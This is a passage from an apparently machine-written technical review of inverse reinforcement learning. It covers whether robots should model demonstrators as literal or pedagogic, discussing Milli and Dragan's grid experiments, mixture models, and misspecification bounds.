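The pedagogic learner was significantly less accurate with people who were doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were trying to teach it. This agrees with the theorem's comparison of the two mismatches. But the literal learner was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic learner even when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant.

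Milli and Dragan also tested the learners on simulated people who followed the two models exactly. With simulated teachers, the pedagogic learner was right almost every time, while the literal learner was right less than 90% of the time. The pedagogic learner's method therefore works when its model of the teacher is correct. It must have lost this lead with real teachers because they differ from the model.

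#### Why the theorem does not predict this

The theorem requires the pedagogic learner to be a best response to the teacher it learns from, but the learner in the experiment was a best response to a simulated teacher. The real participants behaved differently from that teacher, so the theorem no longer guaranteed that the pedagogic learner would do at least as well as the literal learner. A learner with a perfect model of how these 29 people taught would still have done at least as well, but nobody had such a model.

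If the pedagogic learner gains no advantage from real teachers, it is not the better choice for a designer, however many people they expect to teach. Milli and Dragan therefore take their ranking as a reason to use a literal learner whether or not people are teaching.

The evidence for that stronger conclusion is limited. The 29 people who were showing gave eight demonstrations each, or 232 in total. At an accuracy of around 75%, that gives a 95% margin of error of nearly plus or minus 6 percentage points, even if every demonstration is independent. Demonstrations by the same person are probably not independent, which would widen the margin. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the pedagogic learner was a little worse with teachers, equally good or a little better, but it does show that the clear advantage found in simulation did not carry over to real people.

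#### How a good model of teaching can mislead

The orange tile example shows one way a real teacher could mislead the pedagogic learner. Suppose orange is safe and the teacher faces the same choice three times, stepping on white twice and then on orange. The literal learner ends up 88% sure that orange is safe. It expects a person to pass over a safe tile half the time, so the first two steps are only weak evidence that orange is unsafe. The pedagogic learner gives orange only a 26% chance of being safe and guesses wrong. It expects that a teacher would hardly ever pass up two chances to show that orange is safe, and the later step onto orange does not outweigh the first two steps.

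A slow or distracted teacher might behave this way, and so might someone who planned to show the other colors first. The actual routes were longer and involved three colors at once, so this example does not show which mistakes the pedagogic learner made in the experiment. Milli and Dragan suggested that some of the people they asked to teach were simply acting at least part of the time, and they tested that idea with the mixed models described in the next section.

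People also teach in ways the models leave out. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues' model predicted no difference between showing and doing when the goal was in the lower right corner. Yet participants who were showing swerved on the way to it in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those who were only doing the task (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggested that participants may have swerved to signal a direct move toward the goal. A learner that relies on a detailed model of teaching may misread or miss such a signal.

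### What one grid can show

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where *Showing versus Doing* appeared, described the paper's tasks as "two simple, deterministic gridworld problems". Milli and Dragan used only the second. That task had eight candidate reward functions, all known to the learner, and every move had a predictable result. A household robot would have far more candidates to consider, and the true reward function might not be among them.

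The grid's simplicity also makes the result more surprising. The pedagogic learner had the right list of candidate rewards, and the participants had a financial reason to teach well. The model's parameters were even fitted to these participants' routes, which should have favored the pedagogic learner. If it could not outperform the literal learner under these conditions, a designer has little reason to expect it to do so with unfamiliar people and a less accurate model.

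However, the test covered only one model of teaching with one set of parameters. Ho and colleagues chose those parameters based on how the simulated routes looked, not on how well they helped a learner infer the reward. Different values might have produced a more accurate pedagogic learner. In the orange tile example, lowering κ from 5 to 1 reduces the weight the model teacher gives to informing the learner. After the same three steps, the pedagogic learner then gives orange a 60% chance of being safe instead of 26%, and guesses correctly. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the pedagogic learner than against all learners that allow for teaching.

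The participants also believed they were teaching another person. They may have expected their partner to recognize a loop as a deliberate signal, whereas the pedagogic model assumes they were addressing a literal learner. People might teach differently if they knew a robot was watching, and they might adjust if they could see what it had learned. These participants received no feedback during their demonstrations.

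Finally, participants lost no points by teaching. Where teaching is expensive or dangerous, as in driving, people might teach less and behave more like a literal person, which would favor the literal learner. A learner whose κ was lowered to match would also reach conclusions more like a literal learner's.

### Work since 2019

Later papers have not repeated the comparison on new human demonstrations. Milli's 2022 dissertation presents the same analysis of the same participants, but draws the broader conclusion that softmax choice is a robust model of people even when they may be teaching. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used artificial teachers, so their experiments provide no evidence about how real people depart from a model of teaching.

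Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer the most direct challenge to Milli and Dragan's finding that the pedagogic learner lost its advantage with real teachers, but their proof assumes a fully rational teacher. Milli and Dragan's simulations also favored the pedagogic learner when the teacher matched its model, so the proof does not address the result with real teachers.

Two studies with people give some reason to keep trying. In the cooking pilot by Malik and colleagues, people could see how the robot responded, and most preferred the pedagogic one. Ho and colleagues showed the grid recordings to human observers, who were slightly more accurate when told that the demonstrator was teaching. So expecting to be taught can help an observer of these same routes, even though Milli and Dragan's pedagogic learner did not benefit from it.

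*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) lists a wrong assumption about teaching as one known source of error and adds another, a wrong assumption about which options the person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they cannot see the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper could see both would infer that they like flashy packaging. This kind of error could not arise in the grid experiment, because the learners' models included every move available to the participants. Outside the laboratory, a learner may be wrong about both a person's options and whether they are teaching. It could then mistake a choice the person could not avoid for a deliberate lesson.

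Milli and Dragan proposed putting more effort into helping people teach, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to understand. Their ranking and the standard algorithm's results both support this, since literal learners did better with people who were showing than with people who were only doing the task. A designer could tell people what the robot needs to learn, as the experimenters did in the grid, without having to model exactly how each person will teach.

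## Mixing the two models to repair the pedagogic learner

Milli and Dragan suspected that the pedagogic learner no longer outperformed the literal learner with real teachers because some of those teachers were simply acting at times. By their ranking theorem, this would lower the pedagogic learner's payoff by at least as much as the literal learner's, because the literal learner's payoffs from teaching and from simply acting both lie between the pedagogic learner's best and worst payoffs.

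### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan first considered a demonstration mixture, in which each demonstration is either entirely literal or entirely pedagogic. They checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better fit each participant's routes in the grid experiment. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, while the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were asked to teach.

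The better-fitting model does not always show whether someone meant to teach. The first figure means that about three people looked pedagogic although nobody had asked them to teach. Some of the 30% who looked literal may have been teaching in a way the pedagogic model does not describe.

When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest simply acted, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner made almost no mistakes with the teachers, so it must have been right only about two-thirds of the time with those who simply acted.

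They also tried an action mixture, which draws the stance afresh at every step:

P(a | s, r) = α P_ped(a | s, r) + (1 − α) P_lit(a | s, r)

Here s is the person's position, P_ped and P_lit are the two models' probabilities for action a, and α is the chance that any one step is pedagogic (not the exponent in the teaching rule). If everyone shares the same α, α = 0.5 best fits the people who were asked to teach. But even α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 fit far better than either model alone.

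The size of that improvement probably depends more on the two models than on how often people teach. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, one step with almost no probability under a model ruins that model's fit to the whole route. At a temperature of 0.08, the value that Ho and colleagues used to simulate people doing the task, a literal person makes a 2-point mistake about once in 70 billion choices. If the same step is likely under the pedagogic model, mixing in 1% of that model raises the step's probability to almost 1 in 100. A best fit of 0.5 therefore does not mean that people taught on half of their steps.

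When Milli and Dragan fitted a separate α for each person, the values fell into two loose clusters. With simulated people who all had an α of 0.5, meaning that they taught on half of their steps, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. With the individual values, it was right only 90% of the time, because some of those people hardly teach at all. The literal learner again did about as well as before.

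Both mixtures fit the teachers' behavior much better than the pedagogic model alone, which supports the idea that people asked to teach are partly literal. But neither fully explains the result. In simulation, a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy still does better than the literal learner, whereas with real teachers it did slightly worse. Milli and Dragan concluded that real people also differ from the model in unknown ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to those differences.

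### What a learner can infer from each mixture

The two mixtures give different probabilities to the same demonstration. If a fraction w of demonstrations are pedagogic, the demonstration mixture is a sum of two products:

P(d | r) = w Π_t P_ped(a_t | s_t, r) + (1 − w) Π_t P_lit(a_t | s_t, r)

The symbol Π_t means "multiply over all steps t". The action mixture is a product of sums:

P(d | r) = Π_t [α P_ped(a_t | s_t, r) + (1 − α) P_lit(a_t | s_t, r)]

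For a three-step demonstration, the first formula has two terms, one in which all three steps are pedagogic and one in which all are literal. Multiplying out the second formula gives eight terms, one for each possible sequence of stances, such as literal, literal, pedagogic.

The distracted teacher from the previous section steps on a white tile twice and then on a safe orange one. If orange is safe, a literal person takes each step with probability 0.5, while a pedagogic person takes them with probabilities 0.042, 0.026 and 0.978. The second is lower than the first because the teacher now has more doubt to correct. The probability of all three steps is 0.125 for a literal person and 0.001 for a pedagogic one, a ratio of about 120 to 1. In the demonstration mixture, the whole ratio counts as evidence about the person. In the action mixture, each step is evidence only about the stance on that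 step, and the next step starts again at α.

The table shows what four learners infer, with w and α both set to 0.5. The last column assumes that the same person then passes up an opportunity to step on purple, which the learner had judged 50% likely to be safe.

| Learner's model | Orange is safe | Next step is pedagogic | Purple is safe, after one more white step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 88% | 0% | 34% |
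| Pedagogic | 26% | 100% | 4% |
| Demonstration mixture | 86% | 3% | 33% |
| Action mixture | 84% | 50% | 22% |

Either mixture would have prevented the pedagogic learner's mistake about orange. By the time the person moves on to purple, the learner with the demonstration mixture assigns a 97% probability to this person being literal, so it infers little from the extra white step. The learner with the action mixture still assigns a 50% probability to the step being a lesson, so it infers more from it.

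A learner that uses an action mixture can draw conclusions about a person if it also infers that person's α, as the search system in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* did. If α is fixed, the person's actions don't change how likely the learner thinks they are to be teaching at the next step.

### The repair and what it tested

Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic learner the action mixture as its model of the person. They tested it on real demonstrations by people asked to teach, trying different values of α but applying the same value to everybody in each test. The learner was no more accurate than before, even though its model now predicted the teachers' behavior far better.

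The paper's introduction describes this repair as a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is, but the learner in the reported test did not estimate a separate α for each participant, use the demonstration mixture, or maintain a belief about anyone's stance. Milli and Dragan did not try a full latent-stance learner on these recordings. Such a learner might have had an advantage, because each participant gave eight demonstrations and it could have used the early ones to estimate the person's stance before interpreting the later ones.

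#### What a correct mixture guarantees

A latent-stance learner whose prior matches the true share of teachers does at least as well on average as either fixed learner, as noted earlier, provided that its literal and pedagogic models are also right. To see why, write any learner's average loss as

Σ_d P(d) × (expected loss of its report after d)

where the sum runs over all possible demonstrations. If the learner's model is correct, its Bayesian belief is the right one after every demonstration, and the report based on it has the lowest possible expected loss. The literal and pedagogic learners' reports were also available to it, so neither can have a lower average. The same argument applies when the learner names a single reward function and scores a point for being right.

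If half of all people in the lawn example are teaching, a latent-stance learner who sees someone walk on the pavement assigns probability 0.2 to grass being allowed. This happens 62.5% of the time, and the learner's expected squared error is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The learner makes no error after seeing a walk on the grass, so its average loss is 0.625 × 0.16 = 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the literal learner and 0.125 for the pedagogic one.

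The latent-stance learner does fairly well with both literal people and teachers, though it is not the best with either. Its expected loss is 0.18 with literal people, compared with 0.167 for the literal learner, and 0.02 with teachers, compared with zero for the pedagogic learner. It can also outperform both fixed learners when its prior is wrong. In this example, a latent-stance learner that assumes half of all people teach has a lower average loss than either fixed learner whenever the true share is between 27% and 78%.

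This guarantee helps explain why Milli and Dragan's repair failed. If the action mixture had described the teachers accurately, a learner using it should have matched or beaten the literal learner, apart from chance. The weight α is unlikely to be the main problem, because they tried different values. Variation between people can't explain the result on its own either, since the pedagogic learner stayed ahead in simulations that included this variation. The most likely problem is that real teachers do things that neither the literal nor the pedagogic model describes well, in which case no mixture of the two would describe those teachers accurately.

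### Why better prediction can give worse inference

Milli and Dragan point out that a model can become better at predicting behavior but worse for inferring the reward. They prove it with a small example that has two possible reward functions, θ₁ and θ₂, and three possible behaviors. The learner considers the two reward functions equally likely. The nine observations and the probabilities that two models assign to them are as follows.

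| Reward | Behavior | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₁ | x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ₂ | x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂ | x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all nine behaviors when the reward functions are known. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model 2, so the observed behaviors are four times as likely under model 1.

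The inferential likelihood is the probability that the learner gives to the nine true reward functions after seeing the behaviors. Under both models, x₁ proves that the reward is θ₁ and x₃ proves that it is θ₂, so only the three cases of x₂ matter. Model 1 leaves the learner at even odds in each of them, for a total of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, x₂ points to θ₁ with probability 1/3 and to θ₂ with probability 2/3, which gives (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. This is larger than 1/8, so the model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper misprints the exponent as 3, which would give 8/81, less than 1/8, and contradict its own claim.)

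The example relies on a mistaken prior. The learner expects the two reward functions to be equally common, but θ₂ produced six of the nine observations. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, while model 2 overstates how often θ₂ leads to x₂, which happens to compensate for the mistaken prior. If the learner knew that θ₂ was twice as common, model 1 would have an inferential likelihood of 4/27 and model 2 only 16/125, so the model that predicts better would also infer the reward better. In the grid experiment, all the reward functions were equally common, so the learner's uniform prior was correct and this mechanism cannot explain why the repair failed there.

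#### A case in which the prior is correct

Prediction and inference can also diverge when the prior is right. For any model m, the rules of probability give

m(x | θ) p(θ) = m(θ | x) m(x)

The left side measures how well the model predicts behavior x when the reward is known. The right side splits this into the probability of the true reward given the behavior and the probability of the behavior regardless of the reward. A model can therefore predict behavior better just by capturing habits unrelated to what the person wants.

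Suppose a person is equally likely to want to go left or right. Their first turn matches their goal 70% of the time, and half of all people make a loop on the way, whatever their goal. Model A has the correct loop rate but assumes that the turn matches the goal 95% of the time. Model B has the correct turn rate but puts the loop rate at only 5%. Averaged over demonstrations (using the geometric mean), the probability of the observed behavior given the true goal is 0.20 under model A and 0.12 under model B. But the probability of the true goal given the behavior is only 0.39 under model A, worse than a coin toss, and 0.54 under model B.

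After seeing only one turn, learners using either model would guess the same goal. They would disagree when several clues conflict, because the learner with model A puts too much weight on the first turn. Something similar may have happened in the grid. Predicting the loops of people who are teaching counts in the pedagogic model's favor, but a learner that uses it may infer far too much from a tile the teacher happens to skip.

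#### Training for inference directly

Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the human model for its inferential likelihood instead, but they note that this is harder to compute because each candidate model must be compared across every possible reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues need no human model because they train a network on behavior paired with known rewards. They prove that with enough data, a robot that pursues the inferred reward approaches the best average result that the demonstrations allow. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that people keep behaving as they did in the training data. If that data contained teachers and literal people in the right proportions, the network would account for both without labels for who was teaching.

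In one of their tests, the demonstrations came close to teaching. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal, without moving the object. The policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

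The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 positions labeled with their rewards. In another version, where the arm demonstrated by circling around the wrong place, reducing the tasks to 80 lowered the result from 78% to 50%, and also reducing the labels to 100 per task lowered it to 2%. The people in the grid experiment gave 464 demonstrations of only eight reward functions, so a network trained on them would have far less to learn from.

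### When a better model of people does help

If better prediction can make inference worse, a designer needs to know when improving a model of people is worth the effort. The limit on reward error that Hong and Bhatia proved, mentioned earlier, applies to reward functions described by a set of numbers, θ:

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) D

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̂ and the true parameters θ*. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters change. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not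 switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding.

This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's example. As the model's predictions improve, D and the limit on the error both fall, but the error can still rise while staying below that limit. A latent-stance model may also fail the condition even if its literal and pedagogic parts both satisfy it, because the sum of two log-concave curves can have two peaks, and a log-concave curve has only one.

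Hong and Bhatia's experiments are encouraging. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events or undervalued future rewards, and found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As Hong and Bhatia blended more of the imitated behavior into the learner's model of the players, the learner estimated the pad's position more accurately.

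In that test, each change moved the model directly toward the behavior that generated the data. Milli and Dragan's action mixture combined two approximations, and neither may have been close to how the participants taught. Better prediction is more likely to help the learner when it comes from describing the person's actual reasoning than from combining two wrong descriptions.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner with the right type of model can often infer the reward reasonably well even if the model's parameters are wrong. For instance, when simulated people were short-sighted, a learner that allowed for short-sightedness but misjudged its details inferred the reward much better than one that assumed softmax choice. If the same holds for teaching, the pedagogic learner's failure in the grid suggests that its model was wrong about how people teach,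 not only about how strongly they try. But nobody has tested this directly.

#### Small errors that no model can rule out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of numbers, as Hong and Bhatia do, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not which behavior is best. Two reward functions with very small values can also be close together yet rank all behaviors in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

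By this measure, no model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, such as softmax choice, can guarantee a small error after every small change in behavior. At a softmax temperature of 1, a person who values tea 0.01 points above coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A very small error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

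This is a worst-case result over a very wide range of reward functions. In the grid, a dangerous tile carried a 2-point penalty, so the learner never had to detect such faint preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still includes the true reward.

Some errors are also much less harmful than others. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error about how much people discount future rewards, or about what their actions lead to, can allow a large error in the inferred reward. But a wrong temperature does no harm by their measure. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that softmax choices depend only on the reward divided by the temperature, so the learner recovers the right reward function on a different scale.

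This does not hold for the pedagogic model, because its simulated teacher also values changes in the literal learner's belief. Rescaling the points in the grid leaves that value unchanged, so rescaling alters how much the simulated teacher teaches. A mistake about noise that is harmless for a literal learner can therefore change what a pedagogic learner concludes about the reward.

### A stance that changes during a demonstration

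Someone might show which colors are safe and then simply walk to the goal. The demonstration mixture cannot represent this change because it assigns one stance to the whole route. The action mixture allows the stance to vary between steps, but it ignores the order of the steps when assigning stances, so it cannot represent a person who teaches for a while and then stops.

A simple compromise is to let the stance persist from one step to the next with some probability. A stance that never changes gives the demonstration mixture, and one redrawn with even odds at every step gives the action mixture. In the distracted teacher example, suppose each step has a 90% chance of keeping the previous stance. After white, white and orange, the learner gives the next step a 25% chance of being pedagogic, compared with 3% under the demonstration mixture and 50% under the action mixture. If the person then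 skips purple, the learner's belief that purple is safe falls to 28%.

Two recent models are more flexible. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer goals that switch partway through a demonstration. At every step, a small neural network uses the history so far to assign a weight to each of several possible intentions. The learner multiplies these weights by how well each intention explains the next action. Because the network has a memory, it can learn that certain events make a switch more likely. In one simulation, an agent became more likely to abandon its goal each time it met a barrier, and the model tracked this change. A teacher might similarly stop teaching once they thought they had made their point.

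However, each intention in this model has its own reward function. When the researchers applied it to recordings of mice in a maze, it separated seeking water, going home and exploring, which are different goals. But a person who switches from teaching to acting still has the same goal. The model could explain a teacher's loops as a desire to walk back and forth over orange tiles, and nothing in it would connect that desire to the reward the person was trying to convey.

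Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, keep one reward function but let the person's planning depth vary. Their model is an action mixture of policies that look different numbers of steps ahead, and a network called a router weights the policies according to the current state. If literal and pedagogic policies replaced these, the model could describe a person whose reward function stays the same but who teaches only in some situations.

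They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

| Model | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Depth weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

The new model predicted behavior better, but the rewards it learned were similar to those learned by the standard method. The average correlations between the two were about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, close to those between repeated runs of the same method. The router could not have improved the reward, because Kim and colleagues first learned the reward with equal weights on every depth and then fitted the router. Training the two together had given worse predictions. The study therefore supports letting a hidden trait vary when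 predicting what people do, but it does not show that this improves reward inference.

Adapting the model to teaching would require replacing its policies and adding a literal learner's current beliefs to its state, because a pedagogic person's next action depends on those beliefs. The router also uses only the current state, but a person's earlier behavior can reveal whether they are still teaching. A suitable model would need a single reward function, as in Kim and colleagues' work, and a memory like the one Sheng and colleagues use.

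A person's behavior can also change as their skill improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. Knowing only that someone's performance eventually catches up with the best fixed choice is generally not enough to recover all their preferences, because they may reveal little about the options they reject. If the person makes softmax choices, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward in terms of how often they visit each state. A beginner who wanders over several tiles may look like a teacher pointing them out, so a learner that tracks when the person switches between teaching and simply acting may also need to track what the person has learned.

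## An observer that infers teaching intent and reward together

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues ran a latent-stance learner, which they call an uncertain pragmatic observer, on the same grid recordings that Milli and Dragan used. The observer infers from a person's route both which colors are safe and whether the person means to inform anyone. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) suggests that such models, which combine planning with inference about a partner's informative goals, could be a starting point for autonomous systems that interpret communication flexibly.

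### How the observer updates its beliefs

The observer considers 16 combinations of eight reward functions and two stances. All eight reward functions start out equally likely. After every move, the observer applies the joint formula from the first section, which requires a literal and a pedagogic model of the person.

The literal model adds occasional random moves to softmax choice:

P_lit(a | s, r) = (1 − ε) exp(Q(s, a; r)/τ) / Z + ε/n

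Q(s, a; r) is the expected total reward from taking action a in position s, as in the first section. Z makes the softmax probabilities add up to 1, n is the number of available moves, and ε is the share of moves that the person makes at random. Ho and colleagues set both τ and ε to 0.05 in their simulations. Allowing for random moves prevents one careless step from practically ruling out the true reward function. With four possible moves, each has a probability between 0.0125 and 0.9625, so a single step can change the literal learner's odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 77.

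The pedagogic model uses the same rule but adds a bonus for informing a literal learner, as in the model that Milli and Dragan used. In the simulations, this bonus had a weight κ of 10, so taking a literal learner from complete disbelief to certainty was worth as much as reaching the goal.

Like the pedagogic learner, the uncertain observer must keep track of a simulated literal learner as well as its own beliefs. For each move, it does the following:

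1. It computes the literal probability of the move under each reward function.
2. It computes the pedagogic probability of the move under each reward function, given the simulated literal learner's current belief.
3. It multiplies its belief in each of the 16 combinations by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It updates the simulated literal learner, using the literal probabilities only.

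The earlier orange tile example shows the effect of the last step. The person chooses between a white tile and an orange one, and orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The parameters are the same as before, with no random moves, and the observer starts by considering it equally likely that the person is teaching or simply acting.

| The person steps on | Literal learner: orange is safe | Uncertain observer: orange is safe | Uncertain observer: person is teaching |
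|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 97% | 98% | 65% |
| Orange, then orange again | 99.9% | 99.9% | 69% |
| White | 34% | 22% | 41% |
| White, then white again | 21% | 11% | 45% |

The first move onto orange is good evidence of teaching, because a teacher who knows that orange is safe makes it 96% of the time and a literal person makes it half the time. The second move adds little evidence because the literal learner is by then already 97% sure that orange is safe, so a teacher has almost nothing left to convey and chooses orange only 58% of the time. An observer that skipped the fourth step would count the second move as heavily as the first and become 79% sure that the person was teaching.

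### Results on the grid recordings

The observer had no labels showing which people had been asked to teach. Its final belief in the true reward function, on a scale from 0 to 1, was an estimated 0.23 higher after watching people who were teaching than after watching people who were only doing the task (t(56) = 6.45, p < .001). Its belief that the person meant to inform was 0.09 higher (t(56) = 3.51, p < .001).

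The second difference is reliable but small, at about 0.9 standard deviations between the two groups of people. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then about 74% of the time a randomly chosen person who was showing would get a higher teaching score than a randomly chosen person who was doing. Each person's score is an average over all eight of their routes, so a single route would reveal less.

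Teaching was easier for the observer to recognize in a second experiment, in which 80 people crossed grids with green "jumper" tiles. Stepping off a jumper could move a person two squares instead of one, with a 75% chance if the jumper was strong and 25% if it was weak. Participants lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak.

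People who were showing jumped more often and took more risks than people who were doing, sometimes trying to leap over a red tile. Even a failed leap signals that they expect the jumper to be strong. The observer's belief that a person meant to inform was 0.17 higher for people who were showing (t(78) = 7.20). By the same calculation as before, about 87% of the time the observer would rank a person who was showing above one who was doing.

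The point penalties probably explain much of this improvement. A literal person has no reason to make an unnecessary jump that loses points, whereas extra steps on safe colors in the first experiment lost none. People seem to use a similar clue. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that people recognize communicative movements because they expect such movements to reveal efficiently that the movements have no external goal. Someone who teaches while also making progress toward a goal, like the father tying his daughter's shoes, gives an observer less of this evidence.

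#### Comparison with the literal and pedagogic learners

Ho and colleagues also ran a purely literal and a purely pedagogic learner. In both experiments, these two and the uncertain observer all learned more from people who were showing. For the jumper tiles, showing raised the literal learner's belief in the right answer by 0.08, the uncertain observer's by 0.09 and the pedagogic learner's by 0.11.

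These figures measure how much each learner gained from teaching, so they don't show which was most accurate. A learner can gain a lot because it does well with teachers or because it does badly with everyone else. In the lawn example, replacing a literal person with a teacher cuts expected squared error by 0.11 for the literal learner, 0.16 for the latent-stance learner and 0.25 for the pedagogic learner. The order is the same as for the jumper tiles, and the pedagogic learner comes first partly because it has the largest error with literal people. A designer choosing between the three would need to know how accurate each is with teachers and with literal people separately.

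The recordings show that people differ in how much they value being understood. Ho and colleagues fitted the literal and pedagogic models to each participant in the tile experiment and measured how much better the pedagogic one fit. Its three extra parameters would give it an average advantage of about 3 by chance. The average was 3.47 for people doing the task and 13.50 for those showing it, with a standard deviation of 8.78 in the second group. The literal model therefore describes the first group adequately. In the second group, some people taught a great deal, while others were hard to distinguish from people who were just acting.

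The estimates of κ vary even more. Among people who were showing, the average was 5.31 with a standard error of 1.35, which for 29 people implies a standard deviation of about 7. These results suggest that the desire to inform is a matter of degree, whereas the uncertain observer allows for only two kinds of people. A learner could instead treat κ itself as the hidden variable, with zero for a literal person. It could then recognize a half-hearted teacher rather than classify them as fully committed or indifferent.

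### People watching the same demonstrations

Ho and colleagues also showed the 464 grid recordings to human observers, each of whom watched one animated route. Half of the observers read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe and dangerous. The others read only that they would watch a partner's demonstration. Two people watched each route under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers.

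Each observer judged whether orange, purple and cyan were safe or dangerous and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They started with a bonus of 15 cents and gained or lost 5 cents for each color.

| Change | Effect on the odds of a correct judgment | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Route by someone showing instead of doing | × 1.5 | + 3.3 points |
| Observer expects to be taught | × 1.14 | + 3.6 points |

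For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, multiplying the odds of being right by 1.5 raises accuracy to 86%, while multiplying them by 1.14 raises it to 82%. The demonstrator's intention to teach therefore helped more than the observer's knowledge of that intention. The effect of the instruction on accuracy was only just significant (Z = 2.02, p < .05).

If human observers behaved like a pedagogic learner, the instruction would make them more accurate on routes by people who were showing and less accurate on the other routes. Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind (β = 0.09, p = .52).

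A non-significant result does not rule out harm, but the published coefficients indicate that any harm was very small. For routes by people who were only doing the task, they imply that the instruction multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.09, with a rough 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.3. At the low end, an observer's accuracy would fall from 80% to 78%. Mistakenly expecting to be taught thus lowered accuracy by a couple of percentage points at worst, whereas in Milli and Dragan's work, pairing a pedagogic learner with people who were simply acting gave the lowest accuracy of the four pairings.

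The instruction raised observers' confidence ratings about as much as real teaching did, but it improved their accuracy much less. There was again no significant interaction (p = .51), so observers who expected a lesson seem to have become more confident even when nobody was teaching them. This overconfidence does no harm when an observer only has to pick an answer, but it could matter for a robot that must decide whether to ask a question before acting.

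The accuracy benefit did not appear with the jumper tiles. There, 320 new observers each watched one person play 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Watching someone who was showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the instruction had no detectable effect (p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest that the observers' expectations could make little difference because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations were so informative.

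### Why people were not misled like the pedagogic learner

The human experiment and Milli and Dragan's test used the same routes but differed in the observers' assumptions, the scoring and the model of teaching.

#### Doubt about whether the person is teaching

Milli and Dragan's two learners were each certain whether the person was teaching, but the human observers probably were not. Those who read nothing about teaching could guess that their partner was trying to help, and those who read that their partner was teaching could still suspect that the partner was careless. The instruction may have made teaching seem more likely without making anyone sure of it. If so, the experiment compared two groups with fairly similar expectations, which would explain why the effect on accuracy was small.

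Even slight doubt that the person is teaching can keep an observer from making the pedagogic learner's mistake. In the earlier example of the distracted teacher, a latent-stance learner that starts 90% sure the person is teaching ends up 75% sure that orange is safe. It makes the mistake only if it starts more than 98% sure that the person is teaching.

This explanation would favor a latent-stance learner over a pedagogic one, but the experiment did not measure what observers believed about their partners' intentions, so it cannot confirm that people reason this way. The instruction may also have barely changed how people interpreted the routes.

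#### Scoring by color or by whole reward function

Ho and colleagues scored each color separately, while Milli and Dragan gave credit only if all three were right. If someone judges each color correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they identify the whole reward function only 73% of the time.

The choice of rule can also change which learner scores higher. Suppose one learner gets all three colors right on 75 of 100 routes and all three wrong on the rest, while another gets all three right on 70 and misses one color on the other 30. The first scores higher by whole reward functions (75% to 70%), but the second scores higher by individual colors (90% to 75%).

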